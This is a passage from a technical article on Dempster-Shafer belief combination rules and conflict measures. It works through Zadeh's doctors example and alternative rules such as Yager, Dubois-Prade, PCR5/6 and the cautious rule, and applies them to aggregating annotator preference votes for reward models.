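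Smets blamed the closed frame, which assumes that the list of possible answers is complete. The patient may have a fourth illness that neither doctor listed, and the contradiction would then be a sign that the list is incomplete. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) notes that his version of the rule omits the division and works with an open list of answers, so κ stays on the empty set. The list may also be incomplete in a comparison between responses A and B if it lacks an option for "both are fine" or "neither is acceptable".

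### Is the rule itself at fault?

Jean Dezert, Florentin Smarandache and Albena Tchamova, who work on combining data from sensors and other sources, reject all of these defences. In *DSmT*, Dezert and Smarandache object that the tumour gets a belief of 1 however small the masses the doctors give it. They also find it absurd that the result is the same when each doctor gives the tumour 0.5. But the elimination argument still applies, because each doctor rules out one illness and two infallible doctors would leave only the tumour. The objection is stronger as a complaint about what the output omits. Here κ is 0.75, and in the original example it is 0.9999, but a user who sees only the final belief of 1 can't tell the two cases apart.

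Dezert and Smarandache also criticise Haenni for discounting the doctors by 20%, asking why he did not choose 15% or 22%. The choice hardly matters in this example, because all three values give the tumour about 0.009 and leave the other two illnesses equal, provided both doctors get the same discount. Cohen's unequal discounts are a more serious problem.

Their best counterexample involves two professors assessing a student. One judges the student very good based on mathematics, and the other judges the student very bad based on English. Both are reliable, so discounting either would misrepresent the situation. They are answering different questions, but a frame that contains only "good" and "bad" treats their judgments as answers to the same question. Annotators who read a prompt differently are in the same position, and a developer could not learn from estimates of their reliability that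 the two readings should be separated.

Tchamova and Dezert, in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, present an example in which one source appears to dictate the result. There are three possible illnesses, X, Y and Z:

- The first doctor puts 0.7 on X and 0.3 on "X or Y".
- The second doctor puts 0.2 on "X or Y", 0.7 on Z and 0.1 on Ω.

The conflict is 0.7, and the surviving products are 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for X and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for "X or Y". Dividing both by 0.3 gives exactly the first doctor's opinion. The result is the same however the second doctor distributes her masses among those three sets, as long as she doesn't put all of it on Z. This can happen even when the conflict is low, so a warning not to use the rule on highly conflicting sources would not prevent it.

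The second doctor has evidence only about whether the illness is Z, which the first doctor has already ruled out. Tchamova and Dezert anticipate this defence and answer that the first doctor has only partial knowledge, so nobody should treat Z as impossible. That is a reason to put some of the first doctor's mass on Ω. With 10% doubt about the first doctor, Z rises from 0 to 0.19 and the first doctor no longer appears to dictate the result. The example does show how much harm assigning a zero carelessly can do, since no later evidence can reverse it.

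Tchamova and Dezert also present a theorem that the whole theory is contradictory, arguing that it allows each source to possess absolute truth but gives 0/0 when two such sources completely contradict each other. This does not prove a contradiction in the theory. Two infallible sources can't contradict each other, so if they conflict completely, at least one assumption about them is false. Ordinary conditional probability is also undefined when the conditioning event has probability zero.

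Finally, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han represented the two doctors as branches of an electronic circuit with three lights. One branch sends 32.5 milliamps to the first light and 3.6 to the third. The other sends 32.5 to the second light and 3.6 to the third. In a software simulation with both branches on, the lights received about 45%, 45% and 10% of the total current. Dezert and colleagues conclude that nature averages the sources, which contradicts Dempster's rule.

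The circuit was bound to give this result, because currents from two branches add up. It combines quantities of electricity, whereas Dempster's rule is meant to establish which of several answers is true. Some problems do resemble the circuit, though. If a developer wants to know how many people prefer each response, adding the votes is correct because they are quantities.

*On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a 2012 paper from the same group of critics, makes the more moderate claim that the rule suits only certain situations, "which still need to be clearly identified". The defenders require at least that the sources be reliable or properly discounted, and that their evidence be independent. Zadeh's example does not refute the rule under these conditions, but it shows that the rule can turn a false assumption into complete certainty without any warning in the output.

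### Torn and split panels under Dempster's rule

The three panels from the first section give the following results.

| Panel | m(A) | m(B) | m(Ω) | κ, discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.405 |
| Split | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Uninformed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the torn panel, the mass for A before normalization is 0.45² + 2 × 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.2925, and dividing it by 1 − 0.405 gives 0.49. In the split panel, A receives mass only when the annotator who prefers B has no useful evidence. That mass is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and dividing it by 1 − 0.81 gives 0.47.

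Like the average, the rule keeps the uninformed panel distinct. It nearly merges the other two and, oddly, assigns more ignorance to the panel with two firm opinions. The small difference would not help a developer tell these two panels apart. If both torn annotators had masses of about 0.406 for A, 0.406 for B and 0.188 for Ω, the rule would give them the same output as the split panel. Only the discarded κ would differ, at 0.33 for the torn panel and 0.81 for the split panel. Zadeh and Ralescu's condition does separate the panels, because two torn annotators with identical masses fit a table without contradictions and the split pair does not.

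The split panel's equal result also depends on both annotators being equally firm. Suppose the one who prefers A assigns it a mass of 0.99 instead of 0.9, and the other still assigns 0.9 to B. Averaging gives 0.495 for A and 0.45 for B. Under Dempster's rule, the surviving products are 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 for A and 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for B, which normalize to 0.91 and 0.08. The output looks like strong agreement on A, even though the panel still has one firm vote on each side. If confident people simply use more extreme numbers, the rule will give their judgments more weight because of how they answer.

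### How panel size changes the result

To apply the rule to plain votes, suppose each vote puts a mass of 0.6 on the chosen response and 0.4 on Ω. Votes for the same response never conflict, and they leave it unsupported only if all of them are uninformative. Three votes for A therefore put a combined mass of 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936 on A, and two votes for B put 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 on B.

If two independent witnesses report the same event and are reliable with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the belief in the event is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, traces this formula to George Hooper, a seventeenth-century bishop who studied the credibility of witnesses.

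Combining the two sides of a 3:2 vote gives

- A: 0.936 × 0.16 = 0.150
- B: 0.064 × 0.84 = 0.054
- Ω: 0.064 × 0.16 = 0.010
- κ: 0.936 × 0.84 = 0.786.

After the division, A has 0.70, B has 0.25 and Ω has 0.05. Larger panels give very different results, even with the same proportion of votes.

| Votes for A and B | Share for A | m(A) | m(B) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:2 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
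| 6:4 | 60% | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.97 |
| 30:20 | 60% | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | almost 1 |
| 505:495 | 50.5% | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | almost 1 |

In a large panel, the ratio of m(A) to m(B) is about 2.5 raised to the power of A's lead in votes, because each extra vote for A divides the chance that A's support is empty by 2.5. A lead of ten votes gives odds of about 9,500 to one, whether the panel has 50 members or 1,000.

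This behaviour makes sense for independent witnesses to a single fact. Suppose 50 people each glimpsed a car that was equally likely to be red or blue, and each has a 60% chance of naming the right colour. If 30 say red and 20 say blue, ordinary probability gives odds of (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to one, that the car was red. If there were only five witnesses and they split three to two, the odds would be 1.5 to one. The larger panel gives stronger evidence that the minority was mistaken.

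The witnesses must be independent. Shafer originally required "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". Daniel gives the example of a doctor who takes two X-rays in the same session. The second may be sharper, but it repeats the evidence of the first, whereas a laboratory test would add new evidence. Annotators can repeat each other's evidence without ever communicating. If 30 people trust A because of the same impressive citation, and 20 trust B because of the same warning, the panel has two arguments, not 50. Combining one mass of 0.6 for each side gives 0.375 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.25 for Ω, whereas treating all 50 judgments as independent would give near-certainty for A.

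Now suppose the 50 people are judging which of two answers they like better, and 60% of the population prefers the shorter one. The 20 votes for the longer answer are accurate reports of those annotators' preferences. More votes should make a developer surer that the share is close to 60%, without moving the estimate toward 100%. The standard error of the estimate falls from about 7 percentage points with 50 people to 0.7 with 5,000.

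A reward model would pass this mistake on to the policy. If 60% of annotators prefer the shorter answer, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, whether there are five annotators or 50. If a developer converted the result of Dempster's rule into betting odds and fitted the rewards to those, the difference would be about 0.97 for five annotators and 9.2 for 50. With 50 annotators, training would treat the longer answer as almost never preferable, although two in five people prefer it.

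## Combination rules that redistribute the conflict

Dempster's rule discards the conflict mass κ and scales up whatever remains, so its output doesn't show how strongly the sources disagreed. Researchers have proposed many alternatives since the 1980s. Most start by multiplying the sources' masses and intersecting their answers, but they differ in where they put the products from contradictory pairs. Each choice makes sense under some assumption about why the sources disagree.

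Write m∩(S) for the sum of the products whose common answer is S, before any division:

m∩(S) = sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs with X ∩ Y = S.

The conflict mass κ is then m∩(∅), and Dempster's rule is m∩(S) / (1 − κ).

### Leaving the conflict on the empty set

Smets's unnormalised rule sets m(S) = m∩(S) for all sets, so κ stays on ∅. For Zadeh's doctors, it puts 0.9999 on the empty set and 0.0001 on the tumour. The rule assumes that both sources are reliable and independent, so any contradiction must mean that the list of possible answers is incomplete. Smarandache and Dezert, in *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion*, object that some lists are complete. They also point out that the rule treats all contradictions alike. The clash between meningitis and concussion contributes 0.9801 to the doctors' conflict and the two clashes involving the tumour contribute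 0.0198, but m(∅) records only the total.

Converting the masses into betting odds removes the warning. The pignistic formula divides by 1 − m(∅), the same normalization that Dempster's rule applies, so the probability of a tumour goes back to 1. Martin (2017) remarks in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* that this step hides the conflict. To keep the warning, a developer would have to save m(∅) before computing any reward.

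The unnormalised rule does have formal justifications that most of its rivals lack. One of them breaks each opinion down into a separate weight for each set of answers. For an annotator with masses on A, B and Ω, the weight for A is

w(A) = m(Ω) / (m(A) + m(Ω)).

A weight of 1 means no support for A, and a weight near 0 means strong support. For example, a vote that puts 0.6 on A and 0.4 on Ω has a weight of 0.4. The unnormalised rule combines votes by multiplying these weights.

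Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, consider all rules that combine the weights for each set separately and leave an opinion unchanged when the other source knows nothing. They prove that the unnormalised rule always gives the least committed result of these rules. This matters under the principle that one should never express more belief than the information supports. If a rule in this class were less committed for even one pair of weights, it would sometimes produce an output that isn't a valid mass function.

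Pichon and Denœux concede that the requirement to combine weights separately is harder to motivate than the one that ignorance should change nothing. Their proof also requires every source to put some mass on Ω, so it doesn't cover Zadeh's doctors unless their opinions are first discounted slightly. Earlier proofs arrive at the same rule, mostly by starting from the requirement that the order of the sources shouldn't matter. According to Pichon and Denœux, some of those proofs are loosely presented as justifying Dempster's rule but actually justify the version without normalization. No such proof can show that a given group of annotators is reliable or independent.

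### Turning the conflict into ignorance

Ron Yager proposed in 1987 that κ should go to Ω:

m(S) = m∩(S) for every set other than ∅ and Ω,

m(Ω) = m∩(Ω) + κ.

This rule assumes that contradictory evidence is unreliable and reveals nothing about the answer. For Zadeh's doctors, it assigns 0.9999 to Ω and 0.0001 to the tumour. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, consider this an honest treatment of the evidence because it doesn't inflate the remaining masses. They also note that the belief in a tumour is far below the 0.01 that each expert gave it. If the mass on Ω is divided equally among the three illnesses, the tumour is still slightly the most probable, at 0.3334 against 0.3333 for each of the others.

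Didier Dubois and Henri Prade suggested a more selective rule in 1988. When two answers contradict each other, their product goes to the union of those answers:

m(S) = m∩(S) + sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs with X ∩ Y = ∅ and X ∪ Y = S.

This rule assumes that both sources are right when they are compatible and that one of them is right when they clash. It therefore assigns the 0.9801 from the doctors' main contradiction to "meningitis or concussion", and the 0.0099 from each of the two smaller ones to "meningitis or tumour" and "concussion or tumour" respectively. The plausibility of a tumour is about 0.02, as in Haenni's model of the case. Smarandache and Dezert ask what happens if both sources are wrong.

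The disjunctive rule takes unions everywhere, even when the sources agree:

m(S) = sum of m₁(X) × m₂(Y) over all pairs with X ∪ Y = S.

It suits a situation in which at least one source is reliable but nobody knows which. No contradiction can arise, because the union of two non-empty sets is never empty. For Zadeh's doctors, the result is the same as under Dubois and Prade's rule, since each doctor put all the mass on single illnesses. (Sentz and Ferson, like some other writers, attach Dubois and Prade's names to the disjunctive rule, which the two also introduced.)

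The rules differ when a source is partly ignorant. If two annotators each put 0.6 on A and 0.4 on Ω, Dubois and Prade's rule gives A a mass of 0.84, while the disjunctive rule gives it 0.6² = 0.36. With five such annotators, the disjunctive rule leaves only 0.08 on A. Its output becomes vaguer as more annotators agree, which is reasonable if four of the five might be unreliable but hard to defend otherwise.

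### Returning the conflict to the answers involved

Proportional conflict redistribution (PCR) divides each contradictory product between the two answers that produced it. Smarandache and Dezert developed five versions, of which PCR5 is the most refined. For two sources,

m(S) = m∩(S) + sum, over all sets Y with S ∩ Y = ∅, of
m₁(S)² × m₂(Y) / (m₁(S) + m₂(Y)) + m₂(S)² × m₁(Y) / (m₂(S) + m₁(Y)).

Each fraction is a contradictory product multiplied by the share that goes to S. The product for meningitis and concussion is 0.9801, and because both masses are 0.99, each receives half. The product for meningitis and the tumour is 0.0099, which is split 99 to 1, giving 0.009801 to meningitis and 0.000099 to the tumour. The product for concussion and the tumour is split in the same way. Meningitis and concussion end up with about 0.4999 each, and the tumour with about 0.0003.

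Smarandache and Dezert argue that Ω contradicts nothing and so should receive no part of the conflict. Sharing the conflict in proportion to mass makes sense if a source that commits more mass to its answer is more likely to be right. The result for the tumour is still strange, because both doctors gave it one chance in 100 and the rule reduces this to about one in 3,000.

PCR5 is much less sensitive than Dempster's rule to small differences in firmness. For the annotator who put 0.99 on A and the one who put 0.9 on B, it gives 0.57 to A and 0.43 to B, where Dempster's rule gave 0.91 and 0.08. PCR5 also allows later evidence to change a belief that has reached certainty. Smarandache and Dezert describe a tracking system whose belief that a vehicle is a truck has reached 1. Under Dempster's rule, no number of later sensor reports can change that belief. Under PCR5, a report that puts 0.9 on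 "car" and 0.1 on "truck" reduces it to 0.57, and another that puts 0.6 on "car" reduces it to 0.48.

With three or more sources, the result depends on how the rule compares a lone dissenter with several people who agree. Suppose one annotator puts 0.2 on A, and two others put 0.3 and 0.4 on B. The conflict to redistribute is the product of these masses, 0.024. PCR5 multiplies the masses on each side and splits the conflict in proportion to the results, 0.2 for A and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 for B. A gets 0.015 and B gets 0.009. B gets less, even though two annotators support it, because multiplying their masses gives a number smaller than either one.

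*Toward a combination rule to deal with partial conflict and specificity* (Martin and Osswald, 2008) sets out PCR6 and several extensions. PCR6 adds the masses instead of multiplying them, so it compares 0.2 with 0.7, and A receives 0.005 and B 0.019. The two rules differ greatly when annotators vote with complete certainty. If 99 annotators put all their mass on A and one puts all of it on B, PCR5 compares 1 with 1 and returns an even split, while PCR6 returns 0.99 for A, which is its share of the votes.

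However, adding a completely uninformed annotator to the split panel changes nothing under PCR5, but under PCR6 the newcomer's mass of 1 on Ω also receives a share of the conflict, which raises the combined ignorance from 0.01 to 0.30.

### Averaging the opinions

The average doesn't multiply masses at all:

m(S) = (m₁(S) + … + mₙ(S)) / n.

For Zadeh's doctors, averaging gives 0.495 to meningitis, 0.495 to concussion and 0.01 to the tumour. Martin recommends it for sources that depend on each other, because combining an opinion with a copy of itself leaves it unchanged. Most rules based on multiplication lack this property, called idempotence. But averaging doesn't strengthen a belief when independent sources agree, so two witnesses who each justify a belief of 0.6 still justify only 0.6 together. As Sentz and Ferson point out, the average also doesn't show that the sources conflicted.

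In 2000, Catherine Murphy proposed averaging the n opinions first and then using Dempster's rule to combine n copies of the average. Evidence still accumulates, but no single source can rule out an answer. For Zadeh's doctors, combining the average with itself gives 0.4999 to each of the two main illnesses and 0.0002 to the tumour. The conflict mass is 0.51, compared with 0.9999 for the original reports, but this lower figure measures conflict between two copies of the average rather than between the two doctors.

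Murphy's method also has the same problem that made Dempster's rule unsuitable for large panels. If 30 annotators each put 0.6 on A and 20 each put 0.6 on B, the average is 0.36 for A, 0.24 for B and 0.4 for Ω. Combining 50 copies of this average gives A a mass of 0.9998.

### Counting shared evidence once

Multiplying masses counts shared evidence more than once. To avoid this, Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies*, proposed the cautious rule. It uses the weights described above, but takes the smallest weight for each set instead of the product:

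w(S) = min(w₁(S), w₂(S)).

A small weight means strong support, so the rule keeps the strongest support that any one source gives an answer and ignores equal or weaker support from the other sources. It assumes that the sources are reliable but may overlap in unknown ways.

In the panel where 30 people trust A because of one citation and 20 trust B because of one warning, the smallest weight on each side is 0.4, so the normalized result is the same as for one vote on each side. But the rule would return the same masses for 49 votes against one, even if all 50 people had reached their opinions separately.

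The formula for the weights requires some mass on Ω, so the rule doesn't apply to Zadeh's doctors as he described them. If each doctor's opinion is discounted by 1%, the normalized version gives 0.495 to meningitis, 0.495 to concussion, 0.005 to the tumour and 0.005 to Ω. Dempster's rule gave the tumour 0.015 after the same discount, because it treated the doctors' small suspicions of a tumour as two separate pieces of evidence.

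### Zadeh's doctors under each rule

The last column below contains the betting probability of a tumour, which each doctor put at 0.01.

| Rule | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Mass on other sets | BetP(tumour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | None | 1 |
| Unnormalised (Smets) | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | ∅: 0.9999 | 1 |
| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | Ω: 0.9999 | 0.3334 |
| Dubois–Prade; disjunctive | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | "Meningitis or concussion": 0.9801; "meningitis or tumour": 0.0099; "concussion or tumour": 0.0099 | 0.01 |
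| PCR5; PCR6 | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0003 | None | 0.0003 |
| Average | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | None | 0.01 |
| Murphy | 0.4999 | 0.4999 | 0.0002 | None | 0.0002 |
| Cautious, with 1% doubt about each doctor | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.005 | Ω: 0.005 | 0.007 |

Dubois and Prade's rule leads to the same bets as the average whenever two sources put all their mass on single answers. The betting formula splits each contradictory product equally between the two answers involved, so an answer x receives m₁(x) × m₂(x) from agreement and half of every product in which only one source chose x. These add up to (m₁(x) + m₂(x)) / 2. The masses contain more information than the average, though. A mass of 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion" shows that the doctors' reports leave the choice between these two illnesses unresolved, whereas the average could equally describe one doctor who finds both likely.

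### The three panels, and why two answers are too few

m(B) equals m(A) in every row of the next table. Every rule gives the uninformed panel m(Ω) = 1, so the rows show whether a rule distinguishes the other two panels from the uninformed one and from each other.

| Rule | Torn: m(A) | Torn: m(Ω) | Torn: m(∅) | Split: m(A) | Split: m(Ω) | Split: m(∅) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.492 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0 |
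| Unnormalised (Smets) | 0.293 | 0.010 | 0.405 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.810 |
| Yager; Dubois–Prade | 0.293 | 0.415 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.820 | 0 |
| Disjunctive | 0.203 | 0.595 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| PCR5; PCR6 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Average | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Murphy | 0.492 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.492 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Cautious, normalized | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0 |
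| Cautious, unnormalised | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.810 |

PCR makes the split panel look indifferent. With two annotators, Ω receives only the product of their ignorance masses, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The remaining 0.99 divides equally because the two sides are equally strong, and the torn panel gets the same result for the same reason. PCR also makes the panel look better informed than its members, who each had an ignorance mass of 0.1. Murphy's method can't distinguish the two panels either, because it starts from the average.

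Yager's rule makes the opposite error. It distinguishes the torn panel from the split panel, but it assigns an ignorance mass of 0.82 to the split panel, whose two members hold firm and opposite opinions. A panel that knows almost nothing can produce the same output. Suppose one annotator has slight reasons on both sides, with m(A) = 0.09, m(B) = 0.09 and m(Ω) = 0.82, and a colleague is completely ignorant. Their masses don't conflict, and combining them gives the same numbers as the split panel. The disjunctive rule gives the split panel an ignorance mass of 1, identical to the uninformed panel.

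Dubois and Prade's rule was more informative than Yager's in the medical example, but the two rules give the same result for a comparison between A and B. A comparison has only two possible answers, so the only contradictory pair is A and B, and their union is the whole frame, Ω. Both rules therefore represent disagreement about which is better the same way as ignorance, as mass on Ω. Most preference datasets consist of such comparisons, so Dubois and Prade's rule loses its main advantage on them.

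Adding a third answer restores part of the distinction. If the frame is {A, B, tie}, the split panel's contradiction, a mass of 0.81, goes to the set "A or B", and only 0.01 remains on Ω. The uninformed panel still puts everything on Ω. Comparing three or more responses at once would have a similar effect. But mass on "A or B" could also come from an annotator who is sure the responses aren't equally good but can't tell which is better.

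The unnormalised cautious rule separates the panels most clearly. It gives a conflict of 0 for the two torn annotators, who have identical opinions, and 0.81 for the split ones. However, adding a completely ignorant annotator to the torn panel changes its result. Each torn annotator has a weight of 0.18 for each response, and these two weights alone would imply a conflict of 0.67 within her own opinion. The decomposition cancels this conflict by giving her a weight of about 3 on the empty set. An ignorant annotator has a weight of 1 on every set, so when one joins, the minimum weight on the empty set falls to 1 and the cancellation disappears. The rule then gives a conflict of 0.67, even though no annotator's judgment contains it. Denœux proves the general result that combining an opinion with total ignorance can change it.

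That leaves Smets's rule, whose m(∅) (the mass assigned to the empty set) differs across all three panels and doesn't change when an annotator with no opinion joins. But m(∅) doesn't measure only disagreement between people, because two annotators who are torn in exactly the same way also produce a conflict of 0.405.

### Order and panel size

A developer would like to add new judgments to an earlier result without starting again. This requires an associative rule, which gives the same outcome however the sources are grouped. Dempster's rule, the unnormalised rule, the disjunctive rule and the cautious rule are associative, but Yager's rule, Dubois and Prade's rule and the PCR rules aren't.

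The effect can be large. Suppose two annotators each put 0.9 on A, a third puts 0.9 on B, and all three put the rest on Ω. If Yager's rule first combines one supporter of A with the supporter of B, most of their mass moves to Ω as ignorance. This leaves little mass on B to conflict with the other vote for A, and A ends up with 0.83. If the rule first combines the two supporters of A, A reaches 0.99, but most of that mass then conflicts with the vote for B and moves to Ω. A ends up with 0.10 and Ω with 0.89.

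Sentz and Ferson, as well as Smarandache and Dezert, describe a remedy in which the developer stores m∩, updates it with each new source and redistributes κ only at the end. Because m∩ is associative, this gives the second result above whatever order the sources arrive in. The method is easy to use with Yager's rule, which requires only the total conflict. Dubois and Prade's rule and PCR6 require a record of which answers produced each contradiction, and Martin warns that storing this takes a lot of memory. If 20 annotators each spread their mass over A, B and Ω, there are 3²⁰ products, or about 3.5 billion. For PCR5, Smarandache and Dezert offer a shortcut that combines all but one source in the ordinary way and redistributes conflict only when adding the last, but the result again depends on the order.

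κ is also less informative for large panels, because it tends towards 1 as sources are added. If each vote assigns mass 0.6 to its chosen label, a single dissenter among 50 annotators gives a κ of 0.6, and two dissenters give 0.84. Yager's rule would therefore assign most of the mass to ignorance when the vote is 48 to two.

Martin describes another rule, developed with Zhou and Pan, for large groups. It groups the votes by answer, multiplies the weights within each group, and then discounts the group by its share of the votes. For 30 votes against 20, the combined support within each group is almost 1, so the discounts leave 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The unnormalised rule then gives

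- A: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36
- B: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- Ω: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24
- ∅: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

With 505 votes against 495, all four masses are close to 0.25, whereas Dempster's rule gave A 0.9999. One dissenter among 50 produces a conflict of only about 0.01. The output therefore follows the vote shares and retains a conflict mass that is largest when the panel divides evenly. However, the rule depends on the assumptions that most sources are reliable and that a source deserves more trust the more it agrees with the others. If the minority has different tastes, the rule discounts its members because they are few.

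### Choosing a rule

No calculation can settle where κ should go. In 1991, Toshiyuki Inagaki defined a family of rules that has an adjustable parameter k and includes both Yager's rule and Dempster's. For Zadeh's doctors, the belief in a tumour is 0.0001 when k is 0, about 0.5 when k is 5,000 and 1 when k is 10,000. Sentz and Ferson found no well-justified procedure in the literature for setting k. Smarandache and Dezert note that the conflict can be redistributed in infinitely many ways and admit that their own rules are as ad hoc as the others.

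Martin and Osswald combine several approaches by sending part of each contradiction back to the answers involved, as PCR6 does, and the rest to their union. One version sets the proportions by counting how many pairs of sources clash. With two sources, there is only one pair, and it clashes in every contradiction, so everything goes to the union and the rule becomes Dubois and Prade's. This flexibility still requires an assumption, in this case that the number of clashing pairs should determine the split.

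Martin concludes that there is no best combination rule and that the choice should depend on what one can assume about the sources. Votes alone don't show why people disagree, so a developer who applies one rule to a whole dataset makes the same assumption about every disputed pair.

Martin also writes that sources may conflict because they aren't describing the same thing, in which case "one must not combine them". This applies to annotators who read the same prompt in different ways, but every rule in the tables would still merge their votes.

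## Measuring conflict and reporting it beside the result

With any combination rule, a developer can store a measure of the panel's disagreement next to the combined judgment, so that anyone who later trains on that judgment can find the pairs where it hides a dispute. The conflict mass κ is an obvious candidate because every rule that multiplies masses produces it along the way, but it is also affected by things other than disagreement between people.

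### Why κ is not enough

The torn panel's two members hold identical opinions, so its κ of 0.405 comes from conflict within each opinion. Christophe Osswald and Arnaud Martin named this kind of conflict auto-conflict in 2006. The auto-conflict of order s is the mass on the empty set after the unnormalised rule combines s copies of one opinion. Martin notes that it never falls as s increases. For a torn annotator, it is 0.405 with two copies, 0.67 with three, 0.90 with five and 0.995 with ten.

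The same growth occurs in panels that agree. Suppose every annotator favours A with m(A) = 0.8, m(B) = 0.1 and m(Ω) = 0.1. Two such annotators produce a κ of 0.16, and 20 produce 0.88, which is higher than the split panel's 0.81. A developer who sorted preference pairs by κ would therefore rank a large panel that unanimously leans towards A as more conflicted than two people who flatly contradict each other.

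One remedy is to measure the conflict inside each opinion separately. Each torn annotator has an auto-conflict of 0.405, while the members of the split panel have none, so their κ of 0.81 must come from the difference between them. Daniel (2011), in *Non-conflicting and Conflicting Parts of Belief Functions*, goes further and proves that almost any opinion about two answers is the Dempster combination of two unique parts. One part supports at most one answer, and the other supports both equally. If m(A) = a and m(B) = b, with a at least as large as b, the first part puts (a − b)/(1 − b) on A and the rest on Ω. The second puts

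b(1 − b) / (1 − a + ab − b²)

on each answer. For the annotator who seemed to remember a dangerous dose (0.6 for A, 0.1 for B), this gives a lean of 0.56 towards A and an even 0.2 on each side. A torn annotator has only the even part, a member of the split panel has only the lean, and an uninformed annotator has neither. Storing both parts for each annotator would keep the three panels apart, though a developer with large panels would still want a single number for each pair.

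### Distance between opinions

Another approach measures how far apart two opinions are. The most widely used distance in evidence theory, which Anne-Laure Jousselme and colleagues proposed in 2001, is

d(m₁, m₂) = √(½ × sum, over all sets X and Y, of (m₁(X) − m₂(X)) × (m₁(Y) − m₂(Y)) × |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|).

The last fraction makes differences between overlapping sets count less than differences between disjoint ones. In the split panel, the masses differ by 0.9 on A and by −0.9 on B. A and B don't overlap, so the distance is √(½ × (0.81 + 0.81)) = 0.9. Identical opinions have a distance of 0, so the torn panel no longer appears to be in conflict.

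However, an annotator who puts 0.9 on A is also at a distance of 0.64 from a colleague who knows nothing, even though the two don't contradict each other.

Weiru Liu responded in 2006 by reporting κ together with the largest difference between the betting probabilities that the two opinions give to any one set of answers. Only the split panel scores high on both, at (0.81, 0.9). The torn panel scores (0.405, 0), and the firm annotator with the ignorant colleague scores (0, 0.45).

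The pair can still mislead. Suppose one annotator gives A 0.55 and B 0.45, and another gives A 0.95 and B 0.05. Both favour A, but Liu's measure is (0.455, 0.4). In *A Comparison of Plausibility Conflict and of Conflict Based on Amount of Uncertainty*, Daniel objects that such measures count a difference in strength as a conflict. He proposes plausibility conflict instead, which first rescales each opinion's plausibilities to add up to 1. With two answers, it is zero unless the opinions favour opposite answers. If they do, it is the smaller of κ and the difference between their rescaled plausibilities for A. It is 0 for the two annotators who favour A and 0.81 for the split panel.

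Whether the first pair should count as a conflict depends on what the measurement is for. Both annotators would choose A, but a reward model fitted to one annotator's judgments would learn a much larger reward difference than a model fitted to the other's.

### Can ignorance conflict with anything?

Two groups of researchers have tried to settle such cases by listing the properties a conflict measure should have. Martin proposes five axioms:

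- Conflict is never negative.
- An opinion has no conflict with an identical opinion.
- The order of the two opinions doesn't matter.
- Conflict lies between 0 and 1.
- Conflict is zero if and only if one opinion is included in the other.

Destercke and Burger (2012), in *Revisiting the Notion of Conflicting Belief Functions*, start from plain sets, which conflict if they have no answer in common. Their list shares the symmetry requirement, but otherwise differs:

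- Conflict is zero exactly when the opinions are compatible, and maximal exactly when no set in one overlaps any set in the other.
- Making an opinion vaguer never increases the conflict.
- Ignorance adds no conflict of its own, a property they call "ignorance is bliss".
- The measure doesn't assume that the sources are independent, or related in some other way, without evidence.

Pichon, Jousselme and Ben Abdallah (2019) set out a later version of this list in *Several shades of conflict*, which also requires that dividing the answers more finely should leave the conflict unchanged. They point out that distances fail both this requirement and the one about vagueness. The vagueness failure appears, for example, when two annotators compare A and B. If both put 0.9 on A, the distance between them is 0, but if one of them then loses all her evidence, the distance rises to 0.64.

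Both lists therefore imply that ignorance can't contradict a firm opinion, and a plain distance violates both. They differ on a torn annotator paired with an ignorant one. Martin's inclusion axiom requires the conflict to be zero, because every set of answers lies inside Ω. Destercke and Burger allow the measure to equal the inconsistency already in the torn annotator's opinion. If two opinions are compatible when every set in one overlaps every set in the other, the suitable measure is κ, which is 0 here. A stricter definition requires all the sets in both opinions to share an answer. The measure is then 1 minus the highest plausibility of any answer after combination, which *Complementary Lipschitz continuity results for the distribution of intersections or unions* (2018) calls the degree of strong conflict. For the torn annotator with the ignorant one, it is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. Destercke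 and Burger conclude that κ is better suited to conflict between sources, because the stricter measure also counts conflict within each source.

The lists also differ on whether identical opinions can conflict. Martin requires zero conflict between them, but Destercke and Burger argue that the answer depends on how the sources are related. If two annotators each give A and B a mass of 0.5, the conflict is 0 when the same consideration sways both and they always choose the same answer, 1 when they always choose opposite answers, and 0.5 when they are independent. When the relation is unknown, one of Destercke and Burger's proposals is to report the smallest conflict that any relation could produce. This is 0 for the torn panel and 0.8 for the split panel, because two opinions that each commit 0.9 to opposite answers must clash at least that often.

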